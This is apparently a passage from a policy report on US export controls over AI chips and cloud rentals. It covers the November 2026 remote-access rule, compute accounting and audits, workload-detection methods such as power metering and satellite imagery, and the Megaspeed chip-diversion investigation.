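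The law changed on 19 November 2026, when the rule on remote access took effect. BIS says in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed it to issue it. The rule still does not require a licence for the rental itself, but it requires one for the chips if the exporter knows that they are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. "Knows" has the same broad meaning as elsewhere in the EAR, so an exporter who ignores red flags about the data centre's tenants can still violate the rule.

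"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. A Blackwell chip like those in Indonesia performs about 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore about 40,000, and the limit is about 300 chips. INF Tech's cluster totals about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the limit.

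The rule also applies to chips that left the United States long ago. If a data centre begins to supply Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if they had no part in the original export. If the data centre was already doing so, the owner or operator has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". This deadline applies to Indosat if INF Tech was using the cluster when the rule appeared. BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user.

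The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and two other countries, regardless of who rents them. This requirement is also in force, although BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still amend it. Companies with American parents are exempt only from this country requirement, so an American-owned data centre in Johor would still need a licence to rent more than 300 Blackwells to a Chinese developer. BIS has also warned that it may respond to governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from their countries.

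How the law applied to earlier rentals remains in dispute. Morrison Foerster writes that the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. A provider that relied on the 2009 opinion therefore cannot be certain that BIS will regard its past business as lawful. But the provider has a reasonable defence, because BIS had told the industry for 17 years that the regulations did not cover such services.

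Chips in American data centres are a different matter because they have not been exported. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in the United States under both the Biden and Trump administrations. As a result, a Chinese developer may now find it legally simpler to rent a large cluster in Texas than in Malaysia.

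The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over both. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips when that access threatens national security or foreign policy. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the bill in 2025, and the House had passed it by February 2026. It had still not advanced beyond the House in mid-November, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

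A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would help a provider that is worried about a customer, but would do little about a provider that prefers not to investigate its customers.

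### Adding up the computing supplied

A provider can work out from its logs roughly how much computing each customer has received. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

computing supplied (FLOP) = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. For a cluster the size of INF Tech's, running for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

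2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ × 2,304 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so this cluster could complete more than five such training runs in three months. Its total over those months would also come close to the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Developers now get more from each operation, so a company using that much computing power today should end up with a considerably better model. The 2023 executive order would have required American providers to report foreign customers' training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The cluster would need more than 16 months to reach that threshold, which the largest American training runs have already passed by most outside estimates. The cluster is therefore large enough to train a capable commercial model, but a company would need many times more hardware to match the leading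 American developers.

These calculations show what the hardware could do. Nobody has published INF Tech's usage logs, and the chips may have been used to answer users' questions or run hundreds of small experiments. The total also depends on utilisation, and would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ at 30% and 2.2 × 10²⁵ at 50%. Number format matters too, because these chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If providers don't state the format, the totals they report for the same work could differ by a factor of two.

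Avellar and Grunewald distinguish the total computing a customer uses from the rate, which is the computing power available at any moment. BIS set its November limit as a rate, so a customer can stay below it and still do a great deal of computing over time. At 40% utilisation, 300 Blackwells would take a little over four months to supply as much computing as DeepSeek used for V3. A limit on the total would catch this customer, but the provider would have to keep measuring usage. With a limit on the rate, an official can compare the number of chips in the contract with the threshold before the work begins.

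### Auditing the logs

A provider that wants to keep a large customer has a motive to understate that customer's usage, so someone has to check the provider's figures. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which the provider compiles each customer's allotment logs and bills, calculates the FLOP supplied, and reports the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. If the provider cannot measure utilisation, it can multiply the hours billed by a standard assumed utilisation rate or estimate utilisation from the chips' electricity use. They rate the method as moderately effective and fairly intrusive, and would apply it only to heavy users in places where prohibited uses are more likely.

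The auditor can test the accounts by comparing the hours billed with the hours available. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours to sell in 90 days. If its customers' bills account for 14 million, the other 7.6 million are either idle time or work that does not appear in the books. Electricity records help to tell which, since idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. This test detects a provider that leaves out a customer, but not one that lists the customer's hours under another name, so the auditor would also have to trace some payments back to a bank account.

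A customer can stay below the limit by splitting its work among several providers. If it rents 2,000 Blackwells in equal parts from ten companies, each company sees only 200 chips, or 8 million TPP. Chips in ten separate buildings cannot exchange data as fast as chips in one, which makes it difficult to train a single large model on them. This matters much less for jobs that don't depend on one another, such as answering users' questions or testing many small models. The November rule adds up the computing power of data centres that are networked to operate as a unit, but each of the ten providers knows only about its own data centres.

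Providers would therefore have to share information. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform like the ones American banks use to alert one another to suspected fraud. Heim and Egan propose that providers share information on customers approaching the threshold and tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing power customers in each region have bought. A sudden rise in medium-sized rentals by Chinese companies could then prompt a closer look, even if no single account had crossed the threshold.

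Rival cloud providers don't want to show each other their customer lists, and competition law may forbid it. Heim and Egan point to private set intersection, a technique that lets two providers find the customers they share without seeing the rest of each other's list. In a common version, each provider scrambles its customers' registration numbers with its own secret key and passes them to the other, which scrambles them again. A number on both lists comes out the same whichever provider scrambled it first, so the providers can compare the results. But the method matches only identical numbers, and a group that rents through ten subsidiaries has ten different numbers. Providers would have to enter the ultimate parent's number instead, so each would first have to trace the parent correctly.

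### Whether to rent to Chinese firms

Heim and Egan argued that American providers should keep renting computing power to Chinese customers, with checks. They reasoned that a provider can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas the United States cannot recall a chip it has sold. The provider can also see who is using unusual amounts of computing, so the government would get early warning of a large Chinese training run. A blanket ban would give up both advantages, push customers towards less regulated countries and encourage China to build its own industry. They recommended refusing large amounts of computing to organisations on the Entity List and leaving other Chinese customers alone until a serious danger appeared.

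Opponents reply that export controls exist to deny China computing power, and that a rented chip supplies as much as a purchased one. Gottheimer has accused adversaries of "simply renting what they can't buy". Moolenaar welcomed the November rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that the most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". BIS argues in the rule that large amounts of rented computing can be used to train models that support cyber-espionage or weapons design.

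Ending a rental stops future work, but a company that has finished training a model can download it and keep it, so much depends on how quickly anyone could cut the customer off. The cluster in the worked example needs 90 days to supply 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same time BIS has given existing data centres to obtain a licence. A provider that reported twice a year might send in its figures after the customer had finished and left. Heim and Egan's argument is therefore strong for companies that need computing continuously, such as those that run chatbots for millions of users, and much weaker for a single training run. To stop a single run, officials would have to learn about the customer from the contract, before the work began.

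Their argument also depends on the provider being subject to US law. An American company with servers in Virginia must answer a subpoena and can end an account the same day. An Indonesian operator might also cooperate, but it earns its money from the tenant and answers first to its own government. By this reasoning, Chinese customers pose the least risk when they rent from American companies in the United States, which the November rule does not restrict. Leaving those rentals unrestricted would be defensible if the government required the providers to check customers and report large users, but under the Cloud Security Act, as introduced, reporting would be voluntary.

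Tang and Tran suggest that if cloud access tightens while some less advanced chips remain obtainable, Chinese companies could buy hardware instead, which might increase smuggling. Conversely, if H200s become easy to buy in China, fewer companies there might want to rent. The working group behind their memo discussed combining strict checks on Blackwell-class systems with easier access to less advanced chips. Its members generally thought such limits "quite doable" for data centres abroad, because BIS can attach conditions to the export. They saw more legal difficulty with data centres in the United States.

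Heim and Egan wrote that controls on cloud computing need not sacrifice privacy, since providers already collect usage data for billing. That holds for a high threshold such as 300 Blackwells, which cost about $13 million at the roughly $43,000 per chip that Indosat paid. Few university groups or young companies rent that much. But Tang and Tran report that members of the working group warned the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch a customer that can split its work among ten clusters. A threshold of 30 chips, fewer than four ordinary AI servers hold, would cover many innocent researchers and start-ups.

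Billing data would also no longer be enough to find one customer behind many small accounts. Providers would have to compare login times, payment details and patterns of use across all small accounts, including those of people who have done nothing suspicious. Tang and Tran call for rules on what information providers collect, how long they keep it and who may see it.

Reporting to BIS could also cost cloud providers business. A company's use of computing can reveal when it is training a major new model, so customers will want to know whether a report could leak to a competitor. Chinese customers may have legitimate reasons to avoid a provider that reports on them to a foreign government, and more monitoring gives Beijing another argument for domestic chips. Some providers may see an advantage in openness, though. Avellar and Grunewald mention that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is developing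 a scheme to make the use of its American chips more transparent.

BIS tried to limit the commercial damage by exempting recommender systems, so a Chinese online shop can still rent thousands of chips abroad to choose which products to display. The exemption is reasonable if the shop uses the chips only for that, but the shop could also train a language model on them at night, and its contract, payments and monthly bill would look the same.

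## Measurements of what a cluster is running

If the online shop did train a language model at night, its chips' power draw, memory use and data exchange with other chips would change, because these depend on the program the chips are running. Someone who records them can learn something about the program without seeing the code or the data. But the shop also has to train its recommender system, so the measurements would help here only if they could be used to distinguish language-model training from recommender training.

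### How training differs from other work

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides the step into three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chips work out how to change each parameter to improve the predictions, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the optimizer update, the chips make those changes. This phase mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chips' power draw dips briefly. A model that answers users' questions performs only forward passes.

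Another sign of training on a large cluster is that its power draw rises and falls about once a second. Each chip works on part of the batch, and all the chips must combine their results before the next step, so they all calculate and then wait at the same time. The calculation takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, assume that power drops by about 30% during the wait, while *EasyRider* (2026) gives 80% to 95% for large modern clusters. Part of the difference may come from how well developers keep the chips busy while data is in transit.

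Utilities can detect these swings. In a year of grid measurements, Dominion, an American electricity company, found a swing that repeated about every 2.5 seconds (0.40 hertz). *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that it was first mistaken for a stability problem.

Serving a model to users draws power less regularly than training does, because requests arrive at unpredictable times and differ in length, and the software keeps regrouping them. A physics simulation is harder to separate from training, because it also repeats the same calculation at each time step. It may differ from training in using 64-bit arithmetic, or in exchanging data mainly between chips that handle neighbouring regions of the simulated space.

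### Experiments in classifying workloads

In an early public test, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released recordings from a university cluster of seven quantities for each GPU, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. The task was to tell from one minute of data which of 26 neural networks a job was training. Their best method, a random forest, in which many simple decision trees vote on the answer, was right 93% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. On the first minute of a job, when programs are mostly loading data, no method did better than about 83%.

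Tang and colleagues wanted to help operators run clusters efficiently. Every job in their labelled data was AI training, so the result doesn't show that anyone could distinguish training from serving or simulation.

Three experiments in 2026 tested ways to tell what chips are running, with export controls or AI treaties in mind. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables and sampled the current ten million times a second. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe, but the software learned only from examples of permitted work, which included no training, and flagged anything else.

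| Experiment | Recordings | Classes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 3,430 jobs on one cluster | 26 neural networks | up to 93% correct |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | training or not | 98.2% correct |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second traces from one H200 | training, serving or non-AI | 97% correct |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours from one H200 | declared work or not | at least 99.9% of training windows flagged |

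A classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar hardware depends on how varied its training hardware is. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99.4% of the time. When they trained it on a single consumer card, it often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, which is worse than chance. All nine models came from Nvidia, so the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier works on Huawei's chips. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their method on unseen language models, but on only one physical GPU.

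Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when a monitor runs all day on thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of half-minute windows that contained no training. A day has 2,880 half-minute windows, so the classifier would wrongly flag about 88 a day on a chip that did no training. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when three of five successive windows look wrong, and it gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate per chip, a 2,304-chip cluster like INF Tech's would still produce more than 6,000 false alarms a day. An investigator could ignore most of them, because a large training run would set off alarms on hundreds of chips at once.

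An operator may also try to disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise and caught nearly all of those their classifier had examples of. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest unfamiliar disguises, which were designed by someone who had studied the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp caught their hardest disguise 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after adding a rule that checks for the dip in power during the optimizer update. Their four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

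Each method also depends on the operator's cooperation. The built-in counters report through software that whoever controls the server can falsify, so they would suit a cloud provider checking a tenant better than a regulator checking the provider. An external probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it. Kimpson's method also needs an honest recording of the permitted work. Forgetting to record idle time was an obvious mistake, because the monitor was then in alarm for almost all later idle time. But if a little training had slipped into the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

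Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that could be in use within about a year, and they include no method of this kind. Their two checks on end use rely on company records and cloud providers' logs.

### Metering a whole building

One meter on the building's power supply would be far easier to install than a probe on every GPU. Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed a method that detects training by following its rhythm, even as that rhythm speeds up and slows down. In five-minute traces, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of traces without a large run. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of the five-minute traces, but a full day of observation exposed 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small experiments, that disguise increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93%.

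These figures come from simulated power data, because measurements from large facilities are mostly proprietary. The method needs at least two readings a second, and detection fell to 33% at one reading a second. Existing building monitors may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's system reads critical equipment at most once every three seconds.

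A more serious difficulty is that an honest operator may have a good reason to erase the training rhythm from its power draw, so nobody could treat the rhythm's absence as a sign of guilt. The same paper describes a 150-megawatt site where Meta runs 83,000 Nvidia chips, and where the power swings from training could damage equipment or disturb the grid. Meta's engineers wrote software that keeps the chips drawing power during the pauses, which removed the pulses and reduced performance by less than 3%. Kimpson and colleagues also acknowledge that other periodic work, such as processing documents in large batches, can look like training, so the presence of the rhythm is ambiguous too.

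Power is also a poor measure of how much computing took place. The energy a chip uses is roughly:

energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

A chip's energy use per operation varies with the number format, the voltage and even the values being multiplied. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work that could each legitimately use between 1 and 1.4 joules, so an inspector has to accept any total up to 140 joules. If the operator does the declared work with 100 joules, it has 40 left, enough for 50 hidden units at 0.8 joules each.

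Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the real ranges of power draw on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, an inspector with a perfect meter could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. This is a theoretical ceiling, but a schedule they constructed hid at least 41%. An inspector who could re-run the declared work under known conditions, and impose other restrictions, could reduce the ceiling to 5.9%. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud audits estimate a customer's usage from its electricity consumption. This is reasonable if the provider is honest, but it is a weak check on a provider that wants to hide computing.

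### Satellite and thermal images

Analysts who cannot meter a data centre's power use can still estimate its capacity from overhead images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers identify AI data centres by cooling equipment outside the building or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so this estimate also indicates how much power the computers can draw.

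Epoch AI estimated the capacity of a Google building in Omaha from its seven cooling towers. The result, 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit. Its estimates elsewhere ranged from 77% to 118% of a reference value, though it had tuned its model partly on the same data. It expects four out of five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger errors are possible. The researchers once calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site because they had misidentified the type of cooling.

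Converting a site's power into computing capacity requires knowing which chips it holds. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts for its computers and the capacity of 81,000 H100s, assuming it uses Huawei's own chips. Nvidia Blackwells draw about 2.1 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server and network, so the same power could run about 81,000 of them. That would equal about 200,000 H100s, but the site would look much the same in a satellite image.

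Images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI judged one Horinger building operational in August 2026 because it was complete and moving fans had left coloured streaks in the image. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for the same purpose. Heat shows that the equipment is working but not what it is calculating, and a foreign investigator is unlikely to get permission to fly a drone over a Chinese data centre.

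Images of a data center usually don't show who its tenant is. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative", even though the owner is known. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covers include two in Malaysia, where BIS often needs to know whether a Chinese company rents the chips. An image could help officials check that such a site has enough power for the servers its owner ordered, but they would need the rental contract to identify the customer.

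Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database is most likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts. A cluster of 200 H100s needs about a quarter of a megawatt and would fit in an ordinary office building.

### Re-running part of a training run

Inspectors could get stronger proof by repeating part of the training. While a model trains, developers regularly save its parameters in files called checkpoints so that they can resume after a fault. An inspector who has two successive checkpoints and the data used between them can rerun the training from the first checkpoint and see whether it produces the second.

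*SciCheck* (2026) describes how to prevent cheating. The developer divides the run into segments and publishes a hash of the checkpoints, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. After that, a random number that nobody could have known in advance determines which segments the inspector will repeat. *OVIG* (2026) uses a similar replay between recorded states. The repeated results may differ slightly from the originals because chips round numbers in different ways, so the inspector has to allow a small margin.

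The arithmetic is the same as for the random return of chips. If a developer faked 5% of the segments, checking 45 at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one fake. If DeepSeek had divided its V3 run into 10,000 segments, repeating 45 of them would have taken about 12,500 chip-hours, or roughly six hours on the cluster that trained the model.

This establishes that the declared run took place, but not that the developer ran nothing else. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose also accounting for every chip-hour in the data centre. The inspector would verify enough of the declared work to show that too few chip-hours remained for a forbidden run.

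Researchers have tested re-running on small models since 2021, under the name proof-of-learning. The greater obstacle is finding a place to do it, because a developer will not hand its data and parameters to a foreign inspector. The checks would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak this information. Scher and Thiergart called this "a tall order" in 2024 and judged most of the methods they reviewed to be years from use.

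Two other proposals have not been implemented. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that chips issue a signed certificate for each job, stating whether the job is training or serving and where in memory the parameters and data are. Hardware makers' earlier attempts at similar protections had exploitable flaws, and an operator might mix in chips that issue no certificates. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links but only enough outside bandwidth to send text to users. Using the group in a larger training run would then be inefficient, though it could still train a small model by itself.

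### The same trace for different purposes

Two companies could train the same neural network on identical clusters, one using photographs of crops and weeds so that a tractor can spray only the weeds, and the other using drone footage of trucks and missile launchers so that a weapon can find them. If the images are the same size and the companies process the same number at a time, the chips multiply matrices of the same dimensions in the same order. Power use rises and falls at the same moments, memory use is the same, and the chips exchange the same amount of data.

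The traces would differ slightly, because the energy a multiplication uses depends a little on the numbers involved. But no experiment here has linked those differences to the subject of the images, and an inspector would have no examples of secret military training to learn the link from.

Identifying the type of workload a cluster is running may not show what the workload is for. A company could train one language model on customer-service records and another on intercepted military messages. An excellent classifier would label both "training", and even a method as detailed as the MIT challenge's would only name the network. One network in that challenge, U-Net, outlines objects in images. Doctors use it to mark tumours in scans, and the same design can mark buildings or vehicles in satellite photographs.

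Rahman and Tajdari present their method's inability to reveal customers' data as an advantage, because customers could accept monitoring that exposes none of their secrets. This is a good argument for using the method to enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but an inspector enforcing a rule about military end use needs that data.

Re-running a segment of training comes closer to showing what a model is for, since the inspector's computer must process the actual training data. If someone could also examine the images, drone footage of missile launchers would be strong evidence of a military purpose. General data would be much weaker evidence, because someone can later adapt a commercial model trained on ordinary text and photographs for military use with a small set of new examples, or simply connect it to a weapon. Evidence about the users, such as a contract or a military login,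 would then be more informative than any record of the original training.

### Military uses that need few chips

The methods in this section work best on large training runs, but a dangerous use may be small. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, can learn from 1.28 million photographs in 90 passes at about 25 billion operations per photograph:

1.28 million × 90 × 25 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

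This is about a millionth of the computing DeepSeek used for V3. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in about two hours. A system that finds vehicles in drone footage may need a larger network and more images, but one eight-chip server could do even a hundred times as much computing in about a day.

Weapons simulations can also require little computing by current standards. One H100 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, more than 10,000 times the rating of the Sun server found in Changsha, although the two measures are not exactly equivalent. Congress once required a visit to every machine in the Sun server's class that was sold to China, but a laboratory with a single modern AI server would be far below BIS's limit for rented computing, about 300 Blackwells.

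Disguises are also a minor burden for a small user. A 69% loss of speed would be ruinous for a company spending months on a leading language model, but it would lengthen the one-day job on a single server to a little over three days.

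## Megaspeed under every kind of evidence

Megaspeed International, a Singaporean cloud company, is under criminal investigation in the United States and denies wrongdoing. It accounts for about two-fifths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, before any adjustment for doubt. Almost every kind of evidence has come up in its case, including ownership records, customs data, site visits and a serial number in a loan document, but nobody has published power readings or chip measurements from the company.

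### A new company in 2023

7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, created an offshore unit in Singapore in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, 7Road then sold the unit to Huang Le Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le (also known as Alice Huang). In November 2023 her company sold Megaspeed to a Singaporean shell company belonging to Tan Yong Pong, who is now Megaspeed's chief executive, according to the same article.

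Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner, probably four days after that sale. A picture caption in Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) dates the approval to within four days of Megaspeed's creation, but the company had split from 7Road months earlier. If the four days ran from the sale instead, Nvidia approved a company whose owner had changed that same week.

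In the same month, November 2023, BIS began to require licences for buyers with a Chinese ultimate parent. 7Road had already sold the company by then, so the rule may have had nothing to do with the second sale. But that sale replaced an offshore owner, whose shareholders an outsider could not look up, with a Singaporean one.

At the end of 2023, Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash, enough for about 150 chips at the earlier figure of $37,000 each. It went on to import hardware worth about 800 times that amount and has not explained where the money came from. A seller who asked for accounts and a full ownership history could have seen the problem before most of the chips shipped. The public learned these details only in December 2025.

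Megaspeed's age and lack of earlier purchases would have raised several of BIS's red flags, but those flags mostly reflect one fact, that the company was new. Its unexplained funding is more informative, because a new company with real backers can name them.

### Two inquiries and a rush of orders

Tom's Hardware reported that Megaspeed committed in 2024 to buy $2 billion of Nvidia GPUs over the following year. The same year, Megaspeed circulated an investor presentation in Mandarin. According to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which also draws on Bloomberg, the presentation placed the largest cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner in "a specific area" without naming it.

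The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). The statement does not specify the activity, but officials knew of it before most of the chips arrived, since Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have introduced permits for Southeast Asia that day, so both an honest cloud company and a smuggler had good reason to stock up beforehand. BIS published its red flags for AI chip sales that May, too late to influence most of these orders.

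Meanwhile, Singapore's police and customs had begun their own investigation. In February 2025 they started looking into Megaspeed and several other companies over possible false declarations in server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The ministry says Singapore first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June, about four months after its own investigation began.

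### The end-use check of June 2025

In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Jensen Huang said that same month that there was no evidence of chip diversion. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials then carried out an end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. Singapore's police questioned her the same day and impounded her passport.

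Neither government has published the result of the check. The check appears to have taken place in Singapore, but the servers had passed through there on their way to Malaysia, so the officers could question the chief executive but could hardly have counted the hardware. GAO criticised visits of this kind in 2004, when it found that some agents had gone only to the importer's office.

American officials found some of the controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre, according to a letter to the Commerce Secretary about press reports on Megaspeed (Cotton, 2025). Those chips, at least, had not gone to China by then. But a buyer may leave chips in boxes because it rushed to beat a deadline or because it plans to ship them onwards, and the observation doesn't help much in telling which.

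After the check, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation, so officials evidently still had doubts. Those doubts may have come from evidence other than the check.

Nvidia had already decided to stop selling to Megaspeed by the time Megaspeed stopped ordering, but the public did not learn about the "no sell" list until November 2026. Until then, the drop in orders was easy to misread. According to Cotton's letter, Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down on smuggling, which makes it sound as if the crackdown scared the company off.

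### What the customs records added

In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used commercial trade data to show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions, which Cotton identifies as Inspur. In December, Bloomberg published a larger search of Malaysian and Indonesian customs records from 2023 through November 2025. It found at least $4.6 billion in imports, containing 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them Blackwells. These figures imply about $34,000 per GPU, which is a believable price.

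One batch of Blackwells reached Megaspeed in November 2025, even though Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list five months earlier. Nvidia sells mostly through intermediaries, so a dealer with chips in stock could have supplied them. Megaspeed could also have moved chips it already owned from another country.

Nvidia staff had also counted hardware and saw only a few thousand Blackwells in Megaspeed's data centres, reports Cryptopolitan, citing inventory details shared with US officials. Nvidia also inspected separate warehouses. An Nvidia official said the hardware had not gone to China but would not say whether the amount in storage made up the difference.

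The total count attributed to Nvidia is roughly 86,000 chips, which would leave about 50,000 of the 136,000 imported chips unaccounted for. That is also the upper limit of Epoch AI's estimate. The 86,000 figure is much less well documented than the import figure, and it must include many chips in storage. Fewer than 68,000 of the imported chips were older models, so at least 18,000 of the 86,000 must have been Blackwells, far more than Nvidia's staff saw in the data centres.

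### Explaining 50,000 missing chips

A gap of this kind can arise without any smuggling, and each explanation predicts different evidence.

| Explanation | Support so far | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage | Boxed chips in Malaysia, and Nvidia's visits to warehouses | Serial numbers and attestations from unpacked machines |
| Sites missing from the count | Nvidia and Megaspeed have described different sets of sites | Every lease and electricity bill |
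| Lawful resale | No public evidence | Contracts, and a visit to the new owner |
| Errors in customs data | A server that enters two countries can appear twice | Sales records of Nvidia and the server builders |
| Diversion to China | Allegations from unnamed officials | Serial numbers in China that match Megaspeed's purchases |

The customs explanation should be the easiest to test. If Megaspeed sent a server from Malaysia to Indonesia, Bloomberg's data could contain it twice, but Nvidia's partners would have sold it only once. Commerce asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and may already know whether servers were counted twice.

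Storage was a good explanation in mid-2025 but becomes less convincing every month, because chips lose value quickly and a cloud company earns nothing from those it keeps in boxes. Electricity records would help test it. At the figures used earlier, about 1.25 kilowatts for an older chip and 2.1 for a Blackwell, an even mix of 136,000 chips would need roughly 230 megawatts. Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, leased 18 megawatts from the data centre operator DayOne, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). That is enough for about 8,600 Blackwells. Megaspeed has other sites, so the comparison proves nothing until an investigator adds up the capacity at all of them, which would take an afternoon with the full list of leases.

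A random check would be even more telling. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips were really gone, a randomly chosen serial number would belong to a missing chip 37% of the time. By the formula for chip returns, asking for just five chips would give a 90% chance of naming at least one that Megaspeed could not produce:

1 − (1 − 50,000/136,000)⁵ ≈ 0.90

In the earlier national registry example, the same confidence required checking 229 chips. Megaspeed could still show inspectors a chip that was in a box, so this test would distinguish storage from diversion, which counting servers in data centres cannot do. Inspectors would have to power up each chip and request its attestation, because the alleged smugglers in the Super Micro case used replicas.

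Megaspeed said on 12 November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs and that it had cooperated with US authorities, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). An inventory would be the most direct answer available if it lists serial numbers and someone Megaspeed does not pay can check them. It has also become urgent because DayOne is moving to end the Speedmatrix lease, and the servers in that building will be harder to count once they leave.

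### Nvidia's assurances

In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later, it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. It also said that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, and that its cloud services were permitted.

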